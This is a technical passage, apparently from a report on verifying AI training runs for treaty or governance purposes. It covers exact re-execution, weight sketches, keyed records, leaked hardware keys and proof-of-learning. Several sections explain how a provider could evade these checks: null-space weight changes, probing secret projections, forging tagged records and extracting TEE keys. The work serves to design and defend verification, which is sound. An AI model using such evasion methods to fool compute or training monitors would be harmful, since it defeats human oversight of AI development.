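*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used RepOps to train a model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 H100s over about a month. Anyone can rerun any of the roughly 81,000 training steps on a single machine, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and get the same bits. Matching the bits also required fixing the order in which chips combine their results, the order of the data, the random numbers and the treatment of values very close to zero.

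The slowdown was much larger than Arun and colleagues' figures suggest. Standard PyTorch was about five times as fast on 48 GPUs and nearly seven times as fast on eight. The difference from the earlier figures may be due to a faster baseline, since this comparison used compiled 16-bit code. Donaghy and colleagues trained with 8-bit numbers to limit the slowdown, but their model predicted text somewhat less well than a 16-bit version trained on the same data. Hashing the full state at every step took another six seconds, about a fifth of the running time, because it ran on the CPU. They expect to eliminate most of that time by hashing on the GPU.

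Badash and colleagues have the verifier do the extra work instead. Their software simulates the matrix units of a given Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, so the provider can train at full speed and keep no log. It reproduced all 100,000 random test multiplications exactly. The verifier only needs to know which GPU the provider used, and the chip identity in a weight record could supply that. The software covers only matrix multiplication, and they have not yet used it to re-execute a whole model.

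If re-execution is exact, the verifier can hash its own result and compare it with the root in the tagged record. The provider no longer has to keep every snapshot and has no tolerance to exploit. But a company training its largest model is unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown, so for now the verifier may have to accept approximate matches.

### Comparing sketches

A sketch is a short numerical summary that changes little when the weights change little, so the verifier can compare weights approximately without the full snapshot. The simplest kind is a linear projection, in which the recorder multiplies each weight by a fixed number and adds up the products. The recorder can include the result in the tagged record, and the verifier compares it with a sketch of the weights it gets by re-executing the training. The record has to contain the sketch itself rather than a hash of it, because a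 single rounding error would completely change the hash.

Take a model with three weights, W = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), and the multipliers (1, 2, 3). The sketch is

1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.2

A provider that knows the multipliers can add 1 to each of the first two weights and subtract 1 from the third. The altered weights are (1.4, 1.1, −0.8), and their sketch is

1 × 1.4 + 2 × 1.1 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.2

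The change (1, 1, −1) belongs to the null space of the projection, the set of changes that do not affect the sketch. The provider could make such a change just before a snapshot and then give the verifier the honest training history. Re-executing the training would produce the unaltered weights, whose sketch would match the record. A hash of the full file would reveal the change only if the verifier had exact weights to compare it with.

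More projections help less than one might expect. Each rules out only one direction of change, so for a model with two billion weights and 1,000 projections, 1,999,999,000 independent directions remain. The provider can also start from any change δ it wants and remove the part that the sketch would show:

δ′ = δ − QQᵀδ

Here the columns of Q are the projections, adjusted to have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. This removes about one two-millionth of the squared length of a typical δ, so the altered model behaves almost exactly as the provider intended.

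### What a secret projection adds

Suppose instead that the recorder uses a secret key, shared only with the verifier, to draw each multiplier from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The provider now has to choose its change without knowing the multipliers. If the change has length L, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the sketch shifts by a random Gaussian amount with standard deviation L. With a tolerance of 1 per cent of L, the chance that the change passes is

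P ≈ 2 × 0.01 × 0.399 = 0.008

where 0.399 is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre. One projection therefore misses the change with a probability of about 0.8 per cent. With independent projections, the probabilities multiply:

| Secret projections | Chance that the change passes all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| 3 | about 1 in 2 million |
| 4 | about 1 in 250 million |

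In practice, the verifier has to base the tolerance on honest rounding differences. If those differences have length d, a tolerance of 4d would wrongly reject an honest result about once in 1,600 comparisons with ten projections. The odds in the table would then apply to a change of length 400d. A change of length 10d would pass one projection 31 per cent of the time, but would pass all ten only about once in 120,000 attempts. A change no larger than the honest differences would nearly always pass, even with a secret key.

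### How the provider could learn the projection

The provider knows its own weights, so every sketch it can read tells it something about the multipliers. In the three-weight example, suppose the multipliers (1, 2, 3) are secret but the sketches are visible. The provider has the recorder sketch three sets of weights:

| Weights | Visible sketch |
|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| (1.4, 0.1, 0.2) | 2.2 |
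| (0.4, 1.1, 0.2) | 3.2 |

Adding 1 to the first weight raises the sketch by 1, and adding 1 to the second raises it by 2. The provider can therefore add 2 to the first weight and subtract 1 from the second. The result, (2.4, −0.9, 0.2), still has a sketch of 1.2, even though the provider never learned the third multiplier.

The same trick works on a model with billions of weights. With k projections, the provider needs to see the sketches of its original weights, of the weights with the desired change, and of k versions with small additional changes. It can then combine the additional changes so that they cancel the desired change's effect on the sketch. With 1,000 projections, 1,002 sketches are enough.

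Encrypting the sketches does not completely solve the problem if the provider still learns whether each check passed. The provider can gradually enlarge a change until the verifier rejects it. With a single projection, the size of the change at rejection reveals how strongly it affects the sketch, and about 20 verdicts are enough to determine that figure to six digits. More projections make the search harder because a rejection does not show which of them failed. The verifier can also limit probing by investigating every failure, as it would with bad tags.

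Using each projection only once is safer. The recorder could derive the multipliers for each snapshot from the secret key, the chip's identity and the snapshot's number, so the provider could learn nothing about the next projection from earlier sketches and verdicts. The old multipliers would still have to stay secret until the provider had handed over its transcript. Otherwise the provider could try different orders of permitted data until a harmless run produced the recorded sketch. With a 0.8 per cent chance of success per attempt, matching the sketch from one projection would take about 125 attempts on average.

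### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma combine a projection with secret hashes and re-execution. Their obfuscated program re-executes the sampled steps during the run, on the provider's own GPUs and with the same compiled code. This avoids differences between GPU types, but the check runs on machines the provider controls.

For each update of the weights, the program does the following:

1. Before the update, it records hashes of the projected weights, of the optimiser's state and of the batch of data.
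2. After the update, it records new hashes of the projected weights and the optimiser's state.
3. It hashes these entries with the previous record and the verifier's nonce to obtain a random-looking number, which decides whether to re-execute the update. In the main tests, the probability was 1 per cent.
4. If it re-executes the update, it compares the projected weights and the full optimiser state with the recorded ones, and also one weight chosen at random.
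5. If the provider saves a checkpoint, the program records a hash of the entire file, along with the values of some randomly chosen weights.

The projection is public. Its matrices are fixed and appear in the certificate, the file of records that the provider publishes. The verifier applies these published matrices to the finished model. If the projection were secret, the public could not do this without the key.

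The secret parts are the signing key, the random numbers used to hash the optimiser's state, and the "stamps" included in the other hashes. After each update, the program derives a new signing key from a hash of the old one, and the stamps change too. The stamps in effect turn ordinary hashes into keyed ones. Without them, the provider could compute the random-looking number in advance and vary some harmless detail until the program left a dishonest update unchecked. At a checking rate of 1 per cent, the first attempt would usually succeed. A public verifier has to recompute the hash of the finished model's projection, so the certificate presumably reveals that hash's stamp after use.

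The optimiser's state gets a secret, single-use hash. For each number x_r in the state, the program draws a random odd multiplier a_r and a random offset b_r, and computes

h = Σ a_r · [x_r ⊕ (r·a_r + b_r)] mod 2³²

It uses the same random numbers to hash the state after one update and again before the next, then discards them. Two different states give the same h with probability at most one half. After T rounds, each with new random numbers, this probability is at most 2⁻ᵀ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds, apart from a negligible chance of breaking the final hash. The comparison needs no tolerance because the state should not change between the two hashes.

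For the weights, the public projection offers a weaker guarantee. With the multipliers (1, 2, 3), a provider can hide a change to two weights but not to one. Liu and Sharma prove that with l projections per row of a weight matrix, any hidden change to a row must alter at least l + 1 of its weights. If a row has 4,096 weights and the sketch keeps 1 per cent as many numbers, l is 41 and the provider has to alter at least 42 weights. The random comparison of one weight is supposed to catch such changes.

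Their soundness theorem combines these checks. If the program checks each update with probability p, the chance that it misses a false update is at most about

1 − p · (l + 1)/N

where N is the number of weights in the model, and for k false updates the bound is this number to the power of k. This covers the worst case, in which the provider alters as few weights as possible. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, p = 0.01 and l = 41, the theorem guarantees a chance of detection of only about one in five billion per false update. A provider could alter 42 weights in each of 100,000 updates and face a guaranteed risk of about one in 48,000. Undeclared data usually changes most of the weights and the optimiser's state as well, and then re-execution is almost certain to expose it. The chance of detection is then close to 1 per cent per update.

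The theorem also assumes that the provider cannot alter the weights between two updates. A change in the null space then would not change the sketch, and re-execution would start from the altered weights, so neither check would detect it. Liu and Sharma rely on their program to ensure that each update starts with exactly the weights the previous one produced, and the proof treats this as an axiom.

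They tested the projection against an attacker who knows it. They tried to change how a model with 100 million weights answered chosen texts while keeping its other behaviour and its sketch the same. In some attempts, they changed the weights only within the projection's null space. The sketch revealed every attempt shown in their results, at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵. This is encouraging, but in exact arithmetic a change within the null space would not alter the sketch. Rounding probably exposed those attempts, and a more patient attacker might correct for it. A verifier on different hardware might also need a wider tolerance.

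It is not entirely clear how the system applies the tolerance. The tests compare projected values, but the protocol hashes them, and two hashes match only if the values are identical. Even on the same GPU, an exact comparison could occasionally reject an honest update. To save memory, the program recovers the weights from before an update by subtracting the change from the new weights. Because of rounding, this does not always return the old values, especially for weights close to zero.

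In other tests with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma almost always detected random changes to the weights. They also added, removed and replaced training data, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. The statistical method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added data.

The main performance tests ran on one or two GPUs, with models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. Memory use rose by up to 11 per cent for the largest model. The certificate grows with the model and the length of the run, but a verifier can check it piece by piece without storing all of it. The tests do not show how the system would perform on thousands of GPUs, where the program would have to coordinate far more machines.

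All of this depends on the provider being unable to extract the secrets in the obfuscated program, which runs on the provider's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the provider cannot imitate the program, extract its code or modify it without breaking the chain of records. They mention a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly as a stronger alternative, but chose obfuscation because it is faster. To test the obfuscation, they gave a compiled copy of the program to an AI coding agent and asked it to produce a false certificate. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit, and a provider with a valuable model to hide could spend months on the same task.

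## What a leaked key allows, and how the damage is limited

A provider that extracts K from a recorder can compute valid tags on its own machines. Suppose chip 17 holds weights W from a forbidden run when its recorder takes snapshot number 212. The recorder tags the record and sends it to the verifier, but the message has to cross the provider's network, and the provider intercepts it. The provider has already prepared altered weights W′, perhaps from a permitted run. It hashes W′ to get a new root and builds a new record and tag:

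R′ = chip 17 ‖ step ‖ time ‖ number of weights ‖ root of W′ ‖ 212

T′ = HMAC(K, R′)

The provider sends R′ and T′ in place of the originals and deletes W. The verifier computes HMAC(K, R′) and gets T′, because the provider used the same key on the same record. If the verifier asks for the weight file, the provider hands over W′, and its root matches too. The tag still shows that it was made with K, but it no longer shows that the recorder made it, because another device in the building now has K.

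A hash chain adds little work for a provider forging records with a leaked key. After replacing one record, the provider also has to recompute all the later tags. For 10,000 chips with hourly records over 90 days, that means at most 21.6 million tags, or about 108 million calls to the compression function, which is fewer than it takes to hash the four-gigabyte file W twice.

A leaked signing key does the same damage, because the provider can sign R′ with the chip's private key and the check with the public key succeeds. But with signatures, the verifier has no signing key to lose. A server that stores the shared keys of 10,000 recorders is a tempting target, since one break-in could expose all of them. Stolen public keys can't be used to forge signatures. Signatures also narrow down the blame for a leak, because the provider can't claim that the key leaked from the verifier, as it could with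 a shared key.

### What can still expose a false record

An honest recorder never makes two different records with the same number. If the verifier already holds T for snapshot 212 when T′ arrives, it knows something is wrong, although the tags do not show which record is genuine. To avoid detection, the provider therefore has to replace each record before it reaches the verifier. A key extracted after the run does not let the provider replace, undetected, records that the verifier collected during the run.

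Receipts make the replacement harder. The server would return a receipt for T′, but the recorder keeps the chip frozen until it gets a receipt for T. If the receipt is a keyed tag, the recorder needs the receipt key to check it, and a provider that extracted K has probably extracted that key too, which would let it forge the receipt. The server can prevent this by signing its receipts with a private key that never leaves the server, so that the recorder holds only the public key. The provider then has to disable the recorder as well as read its secrets.

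A second recorder with its own key forces the provider to extract two keys. The second recorder should be a different kind of device, because a technique that opens one recorder will probably open another of the same model.

Re-execution tests whether the weights in one record lead to the weights in the next. If the provider invents W′, the segments on both sides of it fail. A more careful provider could use its chips for a forbidden model during the middle 30 days of a 90-day run and fill the gap with 720 hourly snapshots from an old permitted run. Those snapshots come from real training, so the segments between them pass, and only the two segments that join the old run to the new one fail. A verifier that re-executes 100 of the roughly 2,160 segments has about a 9 per cent chance of choosing at least one of those two. The earlier formula for random checks does not apply here because it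 assumes that every false record fails its check. With a third of the records false, it would give a near-certain chance of detection.

Comparing each snapshot with the next can reveal the joins with less computation, since an hour of training normally changes the weights far less than switching to an unrelated model does. If the provider replaces all the records with those of a complete permitted run, there are no joins to find.

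The chip may still hold evidence. An inspector who connects directly to chip 17 can read the last tag in the recorder's memory. In a hash chain, this single 32-byte value shows whether the verifier's copy of the history matches the recorder's.

Any computer that knows chip 17's key can answer a request, even one with a fresh nonce, so the inspector has to be sure that the answer comes from chip 17. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same problem for schemes that locate chips by timing their replies to distant servers. An owner who can read a chip's private key can load it onto a chip somewhere else, which then replies instead.

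### Using the recorder without knowing its key

Even without the key, a provider can get tags on data of its choice by loading decoy weights just before a snapshot. But the recorder fills in the chip identity, the time and the record number, so the provider cannot get a tag for an earlier time or another chip, and each tag uses up a record number. With the key, the provider can choose every field and make as many records as it likes, without leaving a trace in the recorder.

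The security definition for HMAC covers a forger that requests tags on chosen messages, but not one that has the key.

If the recorder keeps K in a separate circuit that returns tags but never the key, an intruder who runs malicious code in the recorder can't copy K but can still have any record tagged, including one with a false date. The forging stops once the verifier removes the code, whereas a copied key would keep working. Records from the affected period are doubtful in either case.

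A careless design can give this power to anyone who can send the recorder a message. Suppose an inspector sends a nonce to ask how many records have been made so far, and the recorder replies with HMAC(K, nonce ‖ number). If the recorder accepts nonces of any length, the provider can pose as an inspector and send 72 bytes that contain a chip identity, a step, a time, a weight count and the root of W′. The recorder adds its eight-byte number and tags all 80 bytes. If records use the format without a hash chain and have the number as their last field, the reply is a valid tag for a false record.

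Key separation prevents this. The recorder derives a different key for each purpose:

K_record = HMAC(K, "record")

K_reply = HMAC(K, "reply")

A tag made with K_reply fails the check for records, whatever the message contains. The derivation is one-way, so a provider that learns K_reply cannot use it to compute K or K_record. If the verifier derives the keys on its own premises and loads only the derived keys into the recorder, the recorder never holds K. The key for the snapshot timetable needs the same separation.

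### One key for every chip, or one each

Suppose a training run spreads a model over 1,000 chips, each with its own shard. If all the recorders share one key, the provider has to open only one of them to forge all 1,000 records of a snapshot. The forged shards all come from the same W′, so they fit together.

If each chip has its own key, opening chip 17 lets the provider replace only shard 17. The other 999 records still come from the forbidden model. The provider could claim that the run actually combined the false shard with the 999 genuine ones, but re-executing the next segment from this mixture would almost certainly not give the recorded weights, because the data pass through every shard and each shard's update depends on the weights in the others. In a run with ten copies of every shard, nine other chips also hold the genuine shard 17, and if they take snapshots at the same step,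 their roots will differ from the false one.

The verifier can keep one master key M at its own premises and derive each chip's key from it, instead of storing thousands of unrelated keys. Chip 17, for example, gets the key HMAC(M, "chip 17"). A provider that extracts this key cannot compute M or the key of chip 18.

Separate keys also make inspections more effective. In Shavit's calculation, a provider with 100,000 chips needs 3,819 of them to finish a run of about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. With separate keys, the provider has to open all 3,819. If extracting a key leaves visible damage, 60 random inspections have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one opened chip. With a shared key, the provider has to open only one chip, and the chance falls to 0.06 per cent.

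This advantage disappears if the verifier accepts a valid tag from any key on its list without checking which chip the key belongs to. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker with its own security laboratory, points out that this is normal in cloud computing. Every Intel processor with the SGX protection system has its own attestation key, but a customer usually wants to know only that some genuine Intel processor is running the program. One leaked key is then enough to impersonate genuine hardware anywhere. A verifier of weight records knows which chips the provider has, so it can limit the damage by accepting chip 17's key only for records from chip 17.

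Even a few leaked keys could help a provider. Some proposals limit how many chips can work together by dividing them into separate clusters. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a small number of compromised devices could carry averaged gradients from one cluster to another. In a data centre where monitored chips exchange data only with certified chips, a stolen key could let an unmonitored chip pass as a certified one.

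### Keys that change in one direction

A recorder can protect its old records by changing the key after each new one:

K_(i+1) = H(K_i)

Each key is erased once the next one has been computed from it. The verifier keeps K_1 and can compute every later key from it. If the provider extracts K_1000, it can also compute the keys that follow, and so forge record 1,000 and everything after it. To forge record 999, it would need K_999, which means running the hash function backwards. It also can't delete record 999 without the verifier noticing, because the verifier expects exactly one record under each key.

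Mihir Bellare, one of HMAC's designers, and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity in a 1997 report on audit logs, which record who did what on a computer. They gave each time period its own key, so that an intruder could alter entries only from the current period onwards. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey published a related design for logs on machines that their owner does not fully trust. A trusted machine keeps the first key, the logging machine hashes its key after each entry, and a hash chain links the entries. An intruder can write false entries after breaking in but cannot read or change the old ones. Liu and Sharma's training recorder advances its signing key in much the same way.

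Forward integrity suits a machine that works correctly until someone breaks into it. A provider that plans to cheat may attack the recorder before the run begins, and whoever has K_1 can compute all the later keys. The method is therefore most useful against attacks that the provider discovers only after making the records it wants to change. It also requires the recorder to erase old keys completely, so it would fail if a key were burned permanently into the chip or an old key survived in a backup.

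AMD's server processors use a hash chain that runs the other way, as Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain. The processor signs its attestations with a key that depends on the version of its firmware. It starts with a root seed, a secret unique to the chip, and hashes it repeatedly. Newer firmware gets a value from near the start of the chain and older firmware a value from further along:

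seed for version 6 = H(seed for version 7)

An attacker who uses a flaw in version 6 to steal its seed can compute the seed for version 5 but not for version 7. After an update, the chip can therefore prove with its new key that it is running the repaired version. Earlier AMD processors had a single fixed key, so updates could not help once an attacker had extracted it.

Hashing the key forwards protects records made before a leak, while AMD's method lets a chip recover after one. But AMD's chip has to keep the root seed permanently, and anyone who obtains the seed can compute the key for every version, past or future.

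### Attacks on hardware keys in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Shavit warned that attackers might steal chips' keys through side channels, such as power use or timing, and use them to fake logs. Researchers have since extracted comparable keys from several generations of server processors. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack on Intel's SGX, which protects single programs (SecurityWeek). Members of the same group extended it to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which also affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. These two protect whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share one server). Shen and Qin attacked "Milan", the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

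| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Access they needed | What they could forge or fake | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap on Intel SGX | A server's attestation key | The server itself and less than $1,000 of equipment | Attestations from that server | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail on Intel SGX and TDX | The key that certifies a server's attestation keys | As above, with control of the operating system | Attestations for programs running without protection | Out of scope |
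| TEE.fail on AMD SEV-SNP | Signing keys used inside a protected virtual machine | As above | Anything those keys sign | Out of scope; no fix planned |
| TEE.fail on Nvidia's protected GPU mode | No Nvidia key, but a genuine attestation from another computer | A forged Intel attestation | The claim that work ran in the protected mode | None given by Chuang and colleagues |
| Shen and Qin on AMD Milan | The root seed | Control of the server's software and stored firmware | Attestations for any firmware version | No action needed |

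WireTap and TEE.fail use a device placed between the processor and its memory modules. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Older Intel processors for personal computers changed the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection to support much larger amounts of encrypted memory.

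Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. They extracted the Intel key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With WireTap, extraction took under 45 minutes, and Intel's checking software accepted the forged attestations, according to a forum post titled *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Separate keys would make the attack slower and easier to notice, but not impractical. If a weight recorder used such a processor in each eight-chip server, the 3,819 chips from the earlier example would occupy 478 servers, and one team working without a break could extract all their keys in about 15 days.

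The group also showed how much damage a leaked shared key can do. The Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, gives all its validating computers the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a single computer and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed confidential contracts across the whole network.

None of these attacks forged a record of weights or extracted a key from an AI chip. An Nvidia Hopper GPU creates an attestation key each time it starts and certifies that key with an identity key built into the device (*EnclaveX*, 2026). Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, without compromising either key. A nonce would not necessarily prevent this, since the other GPU could answer the request while the nonce was still valid. The verifier would also have to check which GPU had answered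 and whether it was doing the declared work.

The AMD attack is a more direct threat to a recorder that runs as a protected program. It extracted signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library inside a virtual machine. A recorder could lose its own key in the same way, even if the processor's attestation key stayed secret.

### Why the vendors' answer does not help here

After the new attack, Intel repeated in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that attacks with such devices are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same view and added that AMD planned no mitigation. The policy makes sense for ordinary cloud customers, who worry mainly about hackers and other customers, since a large cloud company has little reason to physically attack its own servers. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly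 guarded data centres are harder to attack because someone has to install the device by hand.

In the verification of AI training, however, the provider may itself guard the data centre, so it could install the device at night and remove it before an inspection. The attack on Intel's processors also requires control of the operating system, which the provider has.

Several proposed remedies rely on the operator in the same way. *Mind the Gap*, a forum post about a protocol for cloud servers, proposes adding a statement of trust from the data centre operator to the chipmaker's. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain networks now check whether a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or are moving towards accepting only listed processors in known secure places. A list of approved processors would suit a verifier of AI training, but someone other than the provider, such as a treaty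 body's inspectors, would have to vouch for the location and control physical access to it.

Shen and Qin's attack did not need physical access. They loaded their own firmware through a flaw in the chip's built-in start-up code. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 without technical details. They could then reach the root seed, because the permanent memory holding it was protected against reading but not properly against writing. AMD replied in April 2026 that its internal expert saw no need for action, since the attack first requires the flaw disclosed in 2021. That is not very reassuring, because AMD introduced version-dependent keys to keep a flaw in old firmware from endangering attestations from new firmware, and the attack defeats that protection.

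The attacks also complicate Shavit's plan to detect tampering by inspection. A device plugged in next to the memory may leave no mark on the processor, so seals would have to cover the memory slots or the entire server. Shen and Qin's methods permanently change fuses inside the chip, which an inspector with the right tools might detect, but an attack through software alone need not leave physical damage. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspections do. These cases support that aim, but inspectors would need to examine more than the chip.

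### Replacing a leaked key

When the verifier learns of a leak, it revokes the key and rejects any further record that depends on it. Baker and colleagues note that revocation is a standard feature of cryptographic systems and keeps a stolen key from becoming a permanent vulnerability. They also want the keys that sign firmware to be revocable, because a chip's designer normally has the authority to sign updates and could abuse it. A stolen firmware key could do more damage than a stolen key from one recorder, since a provider could use it to make every chip that accepts the key run firmware that logs whatever the provider chooses.

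Revocation only works if somebody notices the leak. The verifier might see two records with the same number, find a tampered chip or read about a new attack on that model of processor. Even then, it will rarely know when the provider first got the key. About four and a half years passed between AMD's notice about the Milan flaw and the publication of a complete attack, and a capable state could have developed its own attack in that time.

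Copies of the tags outside the provider's control limit the damage a leaked key can do to old records. If the verifier received a record in March and can show that the provider extracted the key in June, the leak cannot have produced that record. If the provider already had the key in March, however, the record could be forged, and the outside copy would not reveal it. For 10,000 chips with hourly records, the 80-byte records and their tags take up about 27 megabytes a day. The verifier can also send other treaty members or a neutral body a single daily hash of everything it has received, so that they can later confirm that nobody, including the verifier, has added or changed a record.

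The recorder then needs a new key that does not depend on the leaked one. The provider could compute a new key made by hashing the old one, or decrypt a new key sent under the old one. Normally a recorder with a signing key can generate a new pair and sign the new public key with the old private key, but after a leak the provider can sign a public key of its own. An inspector therefore has to visit the recorder and either read the new public key directly from it or load a new shared key.

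Replacing the key does not help for long if the provider can repeat the attack. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of its current processors through an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The provider could extract the replacement key from those machines as soon as the inspector left. The verifier would have to keep the provider away from the hardware, or move the key into a separate sealed device that erases it when someone opens the case, as Sandia did for its seismic stations.

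## What authentic weight records leave unproved about the training

If the seals hold and nobody extracts a key, a verifier who receives chip 17's record for step 40,000 with a valid tag knows that the recorder read weights with that root, on that chip, at that time. The verifier does not know which data or settings produced those weights. Nobody can work out the data set from the weights alone, so the verifier still depends on the provider's transcript. Even the step number in the record probably comes from the provider's own software, because the recorder reads the chip's memory, not the whole training program.

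A dishonest provider can therefore attach a false transcript to a genuine snapshot. It could pass off trained weights as a random starting point. It could also report one large run as many small ones, each supposedly initialised with the previous run's final weights, as Shavit describes. If the rule limits the computation in a single run, every reported run will then comply and have genuine tags.

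The verifier also can't tell from a single shard whether it belongs to a large run or a small one. In Shavit's scheme, the provider therefore has to keep transcripts for every run, however small, that leaves a snapshot on a sampled chip.

### Checking a history by re-execution

Most methods for testing a transcript build on proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed for two other situations (*Proof-of-Learning*, 2021). In the first, two companies claim the same model, and the one that trained it has to prove this by producing its training history. In the second, a company spreads its training over machines that belong to strangers and wants to know whether they did the work.

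The trainer saves the weights every k steps, together with the settings, hashes of the data and a list of the items in each batch. The verifier then works as follows:

1. Check that the first checkpoint looks like random starting weights.
2. Choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W(t) and W(t+k).
3. Load W(t) and repeat the k steps with the listed data, which gives W′(t+k).
4. Accept the segment if the distance between W(t+k) and W′(t+k) is less than a threshold δ.

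The threshold must be larger than ordinary rounding differences and much smaller than the distance between the results of two separate runs. To save work, Jia and colleagues re-execute only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because they expect a false history to contain bigger jumps than a real one.

They counted a forgery as a success only if it used fewer resources than honest training. They assumed the forger has the final weights, the data and the settings, but not the random choices made during the real run. They argued that working backwards from the final weights would take at least as many resources as training.

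By the end of 2022, other researchers had produced false training histories that passed verification. Some attacks exploited the deviation that the threshold allowed, and others used the fixed rule for choosing segments, which let a forger predict which segments the verifier would check. *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) contributed two such attacks. All seven designers of the original scheme co-wrote that paper.

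Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet prove the scheme secure or insecure. Choosing the best threshold would require a precise model of how small numerical errors affect training, and no such model exists. A proof would also have to show that knowing the final weights does not help a forger find another path to them, which is an open problem in learning theory. Fang and colleagues had no practical attack that used such knowledge, but they expected future versions to need more cryptography, in particular a way for the trainer to commit to its data set.

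Tagged weight records limit how much of the training history a provider can invent. Someone who steals a finished model can make up all the checkpoints that supposedly led to it, but a provider's transcript has to match every snapshot that the recorder tagged. The provider can still claim any training data that lead from one snapshot to the next, and longer gaps between snapshots give it more options.

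### A forger that knows the true run

Shavit calls the stronger goal proof-of-training-transcript. A protocol for it consists of R, the rules for training and reporting, and V, the verifier's test. Let W_t be the weights that the real run produced and T = {M, D, W} its true transcript. The test has to accept honest accounts:

Pr[V(T, W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ₁

A false transcript T′ differs from T by at least δ₃ insertions and deletions in the data, or by at least δ₄ on some measure of the settings. The protocol is "F-hard" if no program that runs for less than time F can turn T into a T′ for which

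Pr[V(T′, W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ₂

It is "J-efficient" if V takes at most time J. The verifier wants a small J and a large F.

The verifier needs a δ₂ close to 1. If δ₂ were 0.01, a forger could fool the verifier 98 times out of 100 without violating the definition. Choi and colleagues' definition for training data avoids this problem by requiring the verifier to reject every false account with high probability.

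Proof-of-training-transcript is harder to achieve than proof-of-learning because the forger is the provider rather than a model thief. A thief lacks the true training history and has no reason to forge one if honest training would be cheaper. The provider can keep most of the true history and alter only the part that breaks the rule, and it may be willing to spend more on this than the run cost. The claim to be proved is also more specific, since an ownership dispute is about who did the training, while a regulator may need to know exactly which data was used. Choi and colleagues point out that proof of the data also proves the amount of computation, which can be calculated from the size of the data set. Proof of the amount of computation does not show which data was used.

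Each record also covers only one shard, so the provider might look for a different model that contains the recorded shard and has a permitted history. Shavit argues informally that this should be about as hard as forging a whole transcript. The invented layers around the shard would need a believable training history, and at every step they would have to send the shard exactly the inputs and gradients that produce its real sequence of weights. Records from other chips at the same step make this even harder, because the invented layers would have to match those records too.

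### What the provider has to fix in advance

The verifier has a natural advantage because the provider must hand over its account before it knows all the tests. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep a collection of tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Several rules about the order of events strengthen this advantage.

The first concerns the start of the run. Jia and colleagues' verifier only checks that the initial weights look random, and statistical tests of this kind are loose enough for a forger to choose a convenient starting point. Shavit's short seed removes most of that choice. Choi and colleagues go further and compute the seed from the data:

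s = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ r)

Here d_1 to d_a are the items in the data set, and r is a 32-bit number that the provider picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. To design a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger must know the weights at that point. But changing one bit of the data changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the whole order. The forger's calculation no longer applies, so it can only guess and try again.

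Fine-tuning starts from an existing model rather than random weights, so a verifier cannot use a random seed to check the starting weights. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, require the existing model to have a valid training record of its own. A verifier that follows this rule may have to check the records of several earlier models before reaching one that started from seeded random weights.

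Shavit also proposes that the provider commit to its settings and data before training by having the firmware log a hash of both. The provider cannot yet know what weights the chip will hold when the firmware takes a snapshot, so it cannot have built a false history that ends at those weights. A recorder with a secret key could include this hash in every record, adding 32 bytes to each. The commitment alone does not show that the provider used the data. The provider could commit to permitted data and train on something else, but it would then have to defend a transcript that does not lead to its own snapshots. The verifier should accept only one commitment per run, since a provider that logged hundreds could later reveal whichever fitted best.

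This method fails when the data do not exist in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at a task, and these depend on its weights at the time. Choi and colleagues can handle data that arrive in large batches, with a new seed for each batch, but not reinforcement learning. This gap is serious because Shavit's examples of possible rules include limits on reinforcement learning.

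At the end of the run, the provider should commit to its checkpoints before anyone chooses which segments to audit. *OVIG* does this with hash trees on a blockchain and no shared key. The provider posts the root of the final model and the root of all its checkpoints. The system hashes these two roots with a public random value that appears only afterwards, and uses the result to select the segments the committee will check. A verifier that collects tagged records as they are made gets a similar guarantee for the recorded snapshots, because it already holds their roots when it draws its sample.

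### Traces of the data in the weights

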